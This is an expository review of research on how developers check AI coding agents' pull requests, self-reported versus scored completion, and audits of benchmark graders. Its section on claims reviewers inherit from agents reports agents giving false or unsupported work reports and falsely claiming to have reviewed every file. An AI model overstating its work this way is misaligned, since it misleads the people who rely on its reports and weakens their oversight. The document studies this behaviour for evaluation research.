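Some tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Checks can also fail because a server times out or because a test was already failing before the agent changed anything. Such failures add up when a project runs many checks, and the changes in the study had eight or nine on average. If each of eight checks had an independent 2% chance of failing for an unrelated reason, about 15% of good changes would show at least one failure, which is close to the rates in the table. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that developers may merge a change when the failing tests have nothing to do with it.

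The paper's definition of passing is also strict. It counts a whole change as a failure if GitHub marks even one check as skipped, neutral or cancelled. By contrast, Manji (2026) notes in *Who Approved This?* that GitHub accepts a skipped or neutral result even for a check that a project requires before merging, and that projects need not require every check.

Checks also differ in what they test. In another of the paper's examples, Copilot fixed a web page that didn't keep the user's chosen view. The fix worked but failed a check on code formatting, and the developer corrected the formatting before merging. Another developer might have merged first and corrected it later, and users would not have noticed any difference. Around a fifth of the merged changes in the study involved documentation, where a failing test is unlikely to be caused by the change. 22% of peripheral developers' merges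 and 14% of core developers' went into a branch other than the project's main one. Work on a side branch is often unfinished, and somebody may check it again before it reaches users.

These explanations could account for many of the merges or only a few. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of them to see which failures pointed to real faults. The study also has no figures for human-written changes in the same projects. If developers merge their colleagues' changes with failing checks just as often, the behaviour isn't automation bias, though it may be careless.

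### How failing checks affect rejection

Developers are less likely to merge agent-written pull requests that fail automated checks. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 71% of which developers had merged. Most merged pull requests had few or no failed checks, while many of the unmerged ones had several. In a statistical model that also included the size of the change and the amount of review, each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

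A failed check is a fairly weak deterrent to merging. One more failed check would reduce a 71% chance of being merged to 68%, and five more would reduce it to about 53%. However, the model did not include which agent had written the change, and merge rates ranged from 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex. Differences between agents, or between the projects that use them, may therefore explain part of the association.

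The researchers also read 600 rejected changes to find out why developers had turned them down. They attributed 99 of the rejections (17%) to failed checks or tests. The largest group, 228 changes, closed without meaningful human involvement. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests, and 38 pull requests were no longer accessible.

Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found a much lower share. They examined 306 unmerged bug fixes by agents other than Codex and attributed 21 of the rejections (6.9%) to failing CI, but they could not find a clear reason for 151 others. Failing CI accounted for 13.5% of the 155 rejections with a known reason, much closer to the 17.6% of accessible rejections in the larger sample. Studies also categorize rejections differently. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related)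 Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers 326 unmerged fixes, counts failed builds (seven cases) separately from failing tests.

It is often unclear why a developer closed a pull request, even after a careful reading. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejections for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found clear evidence that the agent had failed in 35.7% of them, such as a failing test or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to how the project was run, such as someone else having already solved the problem. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

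### Why these shares do not give a false-accept rate

The 17% is the share of rejected changes that developers rejected because of failing checks. An apparent false-accept rate has a different denominator, because it is the share of changes with failing checks that developers accepted. The 17% therefore does not show how often developers act on failing checks or how seriously they take them.

The same share of rejections due to failing checks can occur whether developers accept few or most of the changes that fail checks. Suppose that developers close 1,000 agent-written pull requests, merging 700 and rejecting 300, 51 of them (17%) because of failing checks. If 9 of the merged pull requests also had failing checks, developers accepted 9 of 60 failing pull requests, or 15%. If 140 did, which is 20% of all merges and matches the rate for peripheral developers, they accepted 140 of 191, or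 73%.

The 73% could also be far too high, because changes that developers rejected for other reasons, such as being duplicates or never being reviewed, may have had failing checks too. If 99 of the other 249 rejected changes did, developers would have accepted 140 of 290 changes with failing checks, or 48%.

The figures for core and peripheral developers give the share of merged changes that had failing checks, but not how many failing changes the same developers rejected. Without that number, we can't calculate how often they accept failing changes. Ehsani and colleagues collected the number of failed checks for both merged and unmerged changes, but they published the size of the difference between the two groups and not the counts. A rate based on those counts would still include merges where the failed check was flaky or irrelevant as mistakes by the developer.

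### How much human review agents' changes receive

In Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues' *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. But when the researchers compared changes within the same projects, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The low overall rate of human review therefore seems to have more to do with which projects use agents than with who wrote the code.

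Among changes that received a review, humans alone reviewed 8.1% of the agents' changes, compared with 25.2% of the human-written ones. AI tools reviewed the rest, alone or together with people. Of the comments that people wrote on agents' changes, 26% were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

Apart from instructions to agents and routine commands to other software, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written change and 0.74 per human-written change. That is 42% fewer, even though people took part in both kinds of review about equally often. This is the best evidence in these records that agents' work gets less human scrutiny, but it isn't strong. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and it counts remarks such as "thanks" as well as detailed criticism. Some of the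 excluded instructions could also reflect careful review, since a reviewer may have to read the code closely before telling an agent what to fix.

A careful reviewer who found nothing wrong would leave the same record as one who never opened the file. Duma and colleagues treat a change without comments as unreviewed, though they acknowledge that somebody may have read and approved it without writing anything. Peralta and colleagues found that 79.1% of the 364 merged changes they inspected had neither feedback that led to a revision nor commits by a reviewer, but this figure doesn't show how many of those changes were read either.

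Often no second person is involved. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account submitted and merged the change in 77.5% of merged agent-written pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human-written ones. A developer who gave the agent its task knows what the change is supposed to do, which should help in judging it. But that developer also described the problem to the agent, so both may misunderstand it in the same way, and the developer probably wants the task finished. Even an approval from a different account does not prove that a second person read the code, because agents can submit approvals through people's accounts, as Manji found at his own company.

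### A company that set out to double its output

The public records contain little about how busy the reviewers were. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI coding tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written.

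The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around 50%. The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. In terms of the inspection rule, reviewers acted as though they had a fixed amount of time for close reading and could handle the extra work only by approving it.

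The decline in review seems to have affected all code, probably because there was so much of it and because the company had started to approve some changes automatically. It need not mean that reviewers trusted AI more than people. The researchers compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the order to double output, the AI-labelled changes were about as likely to receive human review as the others, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. If reviewers had trusted AI more, one would expect them to spend less effort on the labelled changes. However, the amount of review does not measure how many faults the reviewers caught.

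### Fixes and reversals after merging

If thinner review had let many more faults through, developers should have had to undo or repair a larger share of merged changes. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but the total grew so fast that developers were still undoing more work than before. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, AI use had increased the number of reversals per developer 1.4-fold and the number of all pull requests 1.8-fold.

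He and colleagues also found that a change's author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store for one body of code) in the week after the merge if the change was AI-labelled. About 45% of all merged changes had such a follow-up, which is to be expected when the average developer was opening dozens of pull requests a month. On its own, the difference might suggest that the AI-written code had more faults.

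It could also mean that developers who were using AI heavily were doing more of everything. To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran the same comparison for pull requests that added new features, which faults in the earlier change should not affect. Authors were 4.8 points more likely to open one of these after an AI-labelled change. The researchers also estimated the gap between the two effects directly. It was 0.3 points after one week and 0.6 points after two, and either could easily be due to chance. Authors were therefore more active overall after AI-labelled changes, with no clear shift towards repairs.

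The test can miss many faults. The researchers did not have data on which files each pull request changed, so they could not tell whether a fix repaired the earlier change or something unrelated. They counted only fixes by the original author, which leaves out fixes by colleagues. Two weeks is also too short to reveal many faults, particularly security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have attached the AI label to safer changes. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but that they cannot rule out problems their measures miss.

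If that conclusion is right, it has at least two possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people had been catching. Or the human comments may have concerned style and design more than serious faults, so losing half of them did little immediate damage. In the study of core and peripheral developers, only 18% to 25% of the review comments on agents' changes were about whether the code worked, and most were about how easy it would be to maintain. That study used public projects, so the company's reviewers may have had other priorities, but its findings make the second explanation plausible. In that case, the harm from having fewer human comments would appear slowly, as the code becomes harder to change.

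### What reviewers say they do

Developers describe themselves as stricter than these records suggest. *Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written ones. Of the respondents, 64.9% rated their initial trust that the code was correct lower for AI-written pull requests, and 10.9% rated it higher. In addition, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code.

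The surveyed developers also said that passing tests reassured them less when AI had written the code. Asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour for human-written changes, but only 23.8% did for AI-written changes. The most common answer for AI-written changes, at 55.2%, was being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. Only 15.0% said their way of verifying complicated AI-written logic is to trust it if the tests pass. This fits METR's finding that maintainers turn down many AI-written patches that have passed automated tests.

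Another question was about what reviewers would do if part of a change seemed probably fine but they could not verify it in the time available. For a human-written change, 19.4% said they would block approval until they had resolved the doubt, and 19.8% said they would approve it and note the uncertainty. For an AI-written change, 43.9% said they would block it and 5.5% said they would approve it with a note.

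People who answered this way should rarely merge an agent's change with a failed check unless they had a good reason. Some of the contrast with the public records may be due to who answered. The researchers gathered 3,873 email addresses of developers from public projects and also advertised on LinkedIn, and 261 people responded. Those who replied to a survey about reviewing AI-written code may well care more about review than most developers. The records of merges with failing checks also end in August 2025, and reviewers could have become warier since.

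The two sources also concern different situations. Most of the survey's questions about AI-written changes lead respondents to think of someone else's submission, and respondents mention whether the person who prompted the AI can explain the code. In the study of core and peripheral developers, the person who merged the change was always the one who had given the agent the task. A developer might demand far more evidence from a stranger's agent than from their own.

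A more basic limit is that the question about blocking assumes the reviewer has already noticed a doubtful part. A reviewer who skims an agent's change and sees nothing suspicious can approve it without breaking their own rule, so respondents may have described their standards accurately and still let faults through. The researchers recruited partly through public repositories, so a follow-up could ask respondents for permission to compare their answers with their merges, including how often they accepted changes with failing checks from agents and from colleagues.

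## People's own reports that work is complete, compared with scored results

When reviewers say how strict they are, a developer says a task is finished, or a student feels certain of an answer, those judgments need checking against the work. The attestation gap is the difference between what people claim about specific pieces of work and how those pieces score when graded independently.

### Pairing each claim with a score

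Researchers ask people whether each piece of work is complete before showing them any results. They then score the work by a standard those people cannot influence, such as hidden tests, and compare each answer with the score to measure the gap.

Comparing totals or averages is much weaker than comparing results piece by piece, because totals can match even when many declarations are false. Suppose developers hand in 100 pieces of work and declare 60 complete, and hidden tests also pass 60. The two sets of 60 could be the same pieces, or they could have as few as 20 in common, in which case 40 of the 60 declarations are false.

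If 45 of the pieces declared complete also passed grading, 15 of the 60 declarations (25%) were false. This is the rate that matters to someone who receives the work and reads the claim. The same 15 pieces are 37.5% of the 40 faulty ones, which is the developers' false-accept rate for their own work. Neither percentage can be calculated from the totals alone.

Confidence ratings can also match accuracy on average without helping anyone choose which pieces to check again. If a person gives every piece a 60% chance of being right, and 60% of them are right, there is no overall gap, but the right and wrong pieces all have the same rating.

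In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants moved on from a task only when they were satisfied with their solution, so their confidence ratings come close to explicit statements that the work was complete. The ratings averaged about 4.25 out of 5 for the silent defects they had fixed and about 4.05 for those they had missed. Among the programmers Kaufman and Murali tested, confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right, and plain-language explanations of the assertions gave them no overall benefit.

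Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants to rate how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these answers were more useful. The ratings averaged 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

The thoroughness ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than others. A manager could therefore learn something from a rating that was unusually low for that reviewer, but little from comparing two reviewers' ratings. The participants also had no reason to exaggerate, though reviewers might have one if their employer used the ratings to judge them.

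Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had scored. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, which narrowed the gap between their confidence and their results. Their average confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

### Certainty about difficult questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared stated confidence with scored results. People with little experience of biology worked on difficult questions and computer-based tasks. Some could use several language models, while others could search the web but not use AI. Participants recorded their best guess and confidence at regular intervals.

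Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Participants were overconfident both with and without AI, but less so with it. When they said they were 100% confident, they were correct about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

That comparison holds stated confidence constant, but people with AI were also more confident in general. Suppose people are completely certain of 10 answers in 100 without AI and 30 in 100 with it. Of those certain answers, 6 or 7 will be wrong without AI, and 16 or 17 will be wrong with it. Anyone who relies on every answer given with certainty will get more wrong answers from the AI users, even though each of those answers is more likely to be right.

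The scoring may exaggerate the gap. Several sets of questions required participants to select every correct statement and no others, so a nearly correct answer could count as wrong. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and people who know the subject might judge their own answers more accurately.

### Satisfaction among 76 developers

*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* reports scored results but gives satisfaction only as group averages. Developers were asked either to automate the management of GitHub projects in Python or to build and query a database in Java. Ten developers (13%) solved every subtask correctly, and all ten had used AI. The totals below are sums of the paper's counts for the individual subtasks.

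| | With AI (62 people) | Without AI (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Subtasks finished** | 159 of 217 (73%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| **Subtasks correct** | 91 of 217 (42%) | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| **Finished subtasks that were wrong** | 68 of 159 (43%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| **Everything correct** | 10 of 62 (16%) | 0 of 14 |
| **Average satisfaction with own solution** | 3.06 | 1.57 |
| **Average self-rated success** | 4.11 | 1.86 |

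The AI users' higher satisfaction could reflect overclaiming or better work. Of the 62, 52 had left something wrong or unfinished, but they had also got about seven times as large a share of the subtasks right, and the subtasks they finished were wrong half as often. A satisfaction score can't be converted into an expected share of correct subtasks, so the averages don't show whether 3.06 was too high, too low or about right.

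The researchers classified a subtask as finished when the developer had carried out the required actions. They did not ask developers to declare each subtask complete, so the 43% is not a rate of false claims.

The two groups also differed in their experience with AI, because the researchers placed developers who had rarely or never used it for programming in the group that worked without it. The groups may therefore have differed in skill or in how harshly they judged themselves. Random assignment would have separated the effect of AI from these differences, but it would not have shown which developers were wrong about their own work.

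Comparing each developer's satisfaction with that developer's results would help more, and the researchers could do this because every participant submitted both code and a survey. If AI users with faulty solutions were as satisfied as those with correct ones, that would be good evidence of an attestation gap. Some of those with faulty solutions probably knew they had failed, since self-rated success varied widely among AI users.

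The developers' own labels for their screen recordings suggest how a gap between reports and scores could arise. Developers with AI spent a larger share of their labelled intervals running code and a smaller share reading it. When the generated code seemed to work, they often went straight to the next step. One told the interviewers that "ChatGPT is always right" and blamed their own prompt for any wrong output.

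### Confidence in being able to check an answer

People may also misjudge their ability to verify an answer. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with constraints. Respondents who had used ChatGPT on a problem reported whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

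Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 81.0%, 66.7% and finally 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share of respondents who believed the solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points above the share of correct answers, which implies that about 82% believed it. The share who said they could prove it was 13.8 points lower, at about 69%.

These percentages may not describe the same people. The questions about belief and proof were for respondents who had used ChatGPT, whereas the researchers calculated accuracy from submitted answers. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), an earlier paper on the third survey, shows how this can distort a comparison. It reports that, of 21 respondents to the second problem, 93.8% believed the solution was correct and 81.0% could prove it. But no whole number out of 21 gives 93.8%, which matches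 15 out of 16, while 81.0% matches 17 out of 21. The 81.0% figure therefore seems to include people missing from the 93.8% figure.

With so few respondents, one person's answer moves a percentage by four or five points. The researchers did no statistical tests. People also joined and left between surveys, so changes over time may reflect who took part.

Hümmer and colleagues did not test whether anyone could check an answer. They acknowledge this and suggest giving people deliberately wrong AI solutions to see whether they find the errors. Without such a test, the study can show that people said they could prove answers on problems where many answers were wrong, but it can't show that any particular person's claim was false. Some claims plausibly were false, since people in experiments by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers after researching them online.

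Respondents may also have changed what they meant by checking. The share who used AI to check correctness rose from 52% in the first survey to 70% in the third. Someone who says they can verify ChatGPT's answer may mean they would ask ChatGPT or another model to check it.

### When satisfaction defines success

Some studies use participants' own reports as the measure of success, so they have no separate score to compare with those reports. For *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use a coding agent on 33 open issues in projects the developers had contributed to before. At the end of each issue, the researchers asked whether the developer was satisfied enough with the fix to submit it as a pull request, and counted a yes as a success.

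By this standard, developers resolved 16 issues. The researchers left out four that developers had abandoned for outside reasons, such as doubts that the issue was valid, and reported a success rate of 55% (16 of 29). In six of the 16 successes, the developer was satisfied with the patch but still had to run tests or complete some configuration. Counting only the other ten as successes gives a rate of 34%. Nobody scored the patches independently, so neither figure measures how many fixes were correct.

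Using satisfaction as the outcome also makes it hard to compare ways of working, because a test that exposes a fault can leave a developer dissatisfied with a patch that would otherwise have satisfied them. Developers who tested or debugged by hand succeeded on 10 of 19 issues (53%), compared with 6 of 10 (60%) for those who did not. This difference doesn't show that testing is useless or harmful, since counting satisfaction as success could make careful developers look less successful.

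The same problem affects the more encouraging results. Developers succeeded on 83% of issues when they gave the agent one part of the task at a time, and on 38% when they gave it the whole issue. Working in steps may well produce better patches, since developers have more chances to notice mistakes. It could also make developers more satisfied because they understand the patch better or have put more effort into it. Hidden tests or a second reviewer could help separate these explanations.

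Developers' satisfaction can reflect judgements that a test suite misses. One developer said a fix worked but wasn't really what they wanted, which no test of the program's behaviour would record. These developers also knew the code and expected to put their names to the result, so their approval probably meant more than a stranger's. The researchers sent the developers their patches afterwards. Tracking which patches maintainers merged, and which later needed repairs, would have provided a useful second measurement.

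### Claims that reviewers inherit from agents

A developer who says work is complete is often relying on an agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared 435 reports from randomly sampled coding sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). Not all of these claims were about whether the work was complete, and an unsupported claim may be true.

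In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. One agent had changed a program to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist when needed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new routine had discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment.

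Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent activity. These averages cover only claims that users noticed. A reviewer who accepts a false report avoids the extra messages and time at first, which makes accepting it look efficient.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* measures how often AI agents explicitly claim to have completed a review when they haven't. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files containing planted errors, and checked whether at least one distinctive line from each file had reached the agent. Agents opened every file in 366 of 1,140 runs with twelve models. In the other 774 runs, agents disclosed the gap in 152, didn't mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed the review was complete in 409.

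At least 53% of the claims of full coverage were false. There were 409 false claims, and at most 366 could have been true, because only 366 reviews were complete. The rate varied considerably between models, and the tasks were long file reviews, so it does not apply to agents' reports in general.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted errors about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file. But an agent can open a file without reading all of it, so a claim counted as true did not guarantee a thorough review.

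Comparing an agent's report with its own records can catch many of these claims. A detector built for the study of the 435 reports does this, and its results closely matched the researchers' own judgements. However, this method depends on complete records, and an agent's tools may give it misleading information.

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied this problem in an assistant that searches a historical archive. A search for documents from 1920 had 4,772 matches, but the assistant's search tool could return only 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". The assistant could therefore report a total of 20 without contradicting anything it had seen.

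Jeffries gave three models the same search results in two versions, one with the original kind of wording and one that stated what was missing or uncertain. Across 1,200 runs, the clearer wording cut unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points for three of the four kinds of omission. It hardly helped with the fourth, where agents confused two numbering systems. The clearer versions also included some instructions on how to treat the results, so the added facts may not explain the whole reduction.

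The wording also changed the verdicts of models acting as verifiers. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers of the first three kinds, and three models judged each one. The models accepted the answers all 90 times with the original wording and rejected the same answers all 90 times with the clearer wording.

In another test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that agents had given. Verifiers who saw only the tool's output accepted 96% of them when asked whether each answer was supported, and 98% when asked whether it was correct. When verifiers also had the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct. Telling verifiers to look for errors did not help when they lacked the information needed to find them.

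Jeffries did not test people, who might find a result count of exactly 20 suspiciously round. But a person who sees only the agent's answer and the tool's output has no direct evidence of the other 4,752 documents. Such a reviewer could honestly report checking every claim against its source and still approve a false total. This need not involve automation bias, since a human assistant using the same tool could pass on the same error.

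### Why people continue without checking

Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without examining it closely. Many described choosing to check less when the task mattered little, when they were short of time or when the system had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The first two reasons fit the inspection rule, and the third fits complacency.

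Others could truthfully say they had been involved throughout, even though they examined little. They approved commands, skimmed summaries or repeatedly told the agent to fix something, and focused mainly on whether the final result worked. One described asking an agent for a feature, trying a few functions and continuing without reading the code.

The interviewees also differed in whether they noticed at the time that they were not checking. One called their lack of checking "more of a discipline problem" than an awareness problem. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Reviewers asked to certify their work on a form can report a check they knowingly skipped, but they will give a sincere and mistaken answer if they did not notice the omission. Because the interviews relied on people's memories of everyday use, they may overrepresent memorable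 failures. One person recalled that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

In the later experiment, participants did more than run the compulsory pre-merge check in 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect. But in 23 cases their checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements. In 35 of those 40, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of the 35 they failed to recognise what it meant.

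In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could run the example or test a cancelled charge and see nothing wrong. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. Several participants asked the agent to check the code or write tests for it. Unless they understood what those tests covered, they were relying on another claim from the agent whose work they were checking.

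## Audits of the graders: how often the rejection itself is wrong

An apparent false-accept rate counts every acceptance of grader-rejected work as the reviewer's mistake, even when the grader was wrong. To find out how often the grader was wrong, someone has to re-examine the rejected work. Several teams did this in 2026, mostly to improve benchmarks, so few recorded what an ordinary reviewer would have decided on the same work. Their results still help correct the apparent rate by showing what share of a grader's rejections are wrong.

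### Correcting an apparent false-accept rate

The earlier example, scaled up from 100 pieces of work to 1,000, shows how the correction works. The grader fails all 300 bad pieces and 10% of the 700 good ones. Reviewers, who do not see the grader's verdicts, accept 90% of the good work and 50% of the bad.

| | Grader rejects | Reviewers accept, out of those |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad work** | 300 | 150 |
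| **Good work** | 70 | 63 |
| **Total** | 370 | 213 |

The apparent rate is again 58% (213 of 370), against a true rate of 50%. Of the 213 pieces that reviewers accepted and the grader rejected, reviewers were right to accept 63 (30%).

In general, if *A* is the apparent rate, *w* the share of the grader's rejections that are wrong and *r* the reviewers' false-reject rate, then

true false-accept rate = [*A* − *w*(1 − *r*)] / (1 − *w*).

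In the example, *w* is 70/370, or about 19%, although the grader fails only 10% of good work, because *w* also depends on how much of the work is good. As agents improve, overruling the same grader therefore becomes weaker evidence of carelessness. If 900 of the 1,000 pieces were good, the grader would reject 100 bad pieces and 90 good ones, so 47% of its rejections would be wrong. Reviewers with the same habits would accept 131 of the 190 rejected pieces. Their apparent false-accept rate would rise to 69%, but 81 of those acceptances (62%) would be correct.

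### Coding tests that demand more than the task states

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had previously recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

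In one task, the instructions asked for table-of-contents lines with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests required two. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, and a reviewer who checked its output against them would be right to accept it. The instructions for other tasks left out requirements that the tests enforced and nobody could reasonably have guessed.

The 30% of tasks counted as broken includes some whose tests are too lenient rather than too strict, because they cover too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review for 4.1%. The 30% may be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, or too high, since the engineers knew they were looking at suspect tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit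 of the whole benchmark that classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

The share of tasks that are broken also differs from the share of rejections that are wrong. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose to 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failed tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, which is the lower count, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them. It could have passed them because the tests were lenient, or because it guessed the hidden requirement or remembered the original solution from its training data. Its 144 failures might include many broken tasks or few.

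Models may solve some tasks by reproducing memorized solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes 31 tasks in an older benchmark that its GPT-5.2 model solved even though auditors considered them almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

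That older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that experts had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI audited 138 that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, some tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so they would crash on a working solution that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task had not requested.

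OpenAI had selected these tasks for their difficulty, and an unfair test makes a task difficult. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, still more than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified*.

Yet the maintainers in METR's study, which used the same benchmark, approved a failed patch for only 1 of 27 issues. This conflicts with OpenAI's findings less than it seems to. An unfair test can reject a good patch, but the patches it rejects may be bad anyway. Maintainers also care about code quality, so they may turn down a working patch that fails an unfair test. And with only 27 issues, the true share could be as high as about 19%.

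An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, had a similar result. Staff examined 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects. Eleven had failed the original developers' tests, and in all eleven the main function was missing or wrong. These two studies come closest to answering the question directly for code, and in both, the tests' rejections were mostly correct. But the samples were small and the agents are now old. If today's agents submit more good work, a larger share of the same tests' rejections will be wrong.

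Published error rates are often hard to use because their denominators are unclear. Datacurve, which has introduced a competing coding benchmark, reports that graders in its audit produced "8% false positives and 25% false negatives". If these are shares of bad and good work respectively, the graders would reject 276 of the 300 bad pieces in the example and 175 of the 700 good ones, so 39% of their rejections would be wrong. If the 25% is instead a share of all rejections, *w* is 25%.

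### Good runs that fail on desktops and websites

End-state checks can also be too strict. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited the scripts that check end states in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of Linux desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had passed 55.9% of the 361 tasks, which leaves about 159 failures. Two researchers independently searched these failures for runs that should have passed. One found 37 and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Both therefore judged about 21% of the scripts' rejections to be wrong, and correcting these raises the agent's success rate from 56% to 65%.

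Many of the scripts recognised only one solution. In one task, the agent had to change a browser's language to Korean. It did this with typed commands instead of the browser's menus, and the script marked the task as failed. In another, the agent had to rename a photo after the mountain in the picture. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

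A third case is more debatable. The task was to add a column to a table in columns A and B of a spreadsheet. The agent used column D, but the script checked only column C. The instructions did not specify a column, though many people would expect the new one to be next to the others. The researchers counted the rejection as an error by the script, but a reviewer who accepted this run would not clearly be right.

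The researchers also checked every run that the scripts had passed and found no mistakes. A weaker agent passed only 22.4% of the tasks. Cui and colleagues' accuracy figures imply about 20 to 30 wrong rejections among its roughly 280 failures, or about one in ten. The share of wrong rejections was about twice as high for the better agent, as the arithmetic above predicts.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found a somewhat lower share on OSWorld. Of 57 re-examined failures, 8 (14.0%) were good runs, and another 2 came from broken tasks. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the share was 21.7%, mainly because the grader compared answers with a fixed text and rejected acceptable alternatives.

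Re-examining the work does not settle every case. In the same study, two groups of people agreed on 85.6% of 104 cases, a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Audit results also depend on the evidence available. Without screenshots, one AI judge found 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14, and another found 6 instead of 10.

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, used a better method to find out which of two disagreeing graders is right. They built 65 simulated websites and graded each agent's run twice. A program checked the requests the agent sent to the server, and an AI judge also looked at screenshots. They sampled 120 of the 3,759 runs, oversampling those where the graders disagreed. A person then labelled the sample without seeing either verdict.

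When the AI judge passed a run that the program had failed, the person agreed with the judge in 34 of 36 cases, so the program had nearly always been wrong to reject these runs. The person also passed 3 of the 30 runs that both graders had failed. The sample overrepresents disagreements between the graders. The full set contained 187 runs that only the AI judge passed and 2,256 that both graders failed. Applying the sample's rates to these totals gives about 402 good runs among the program's 2,443 rejections, or 16%.

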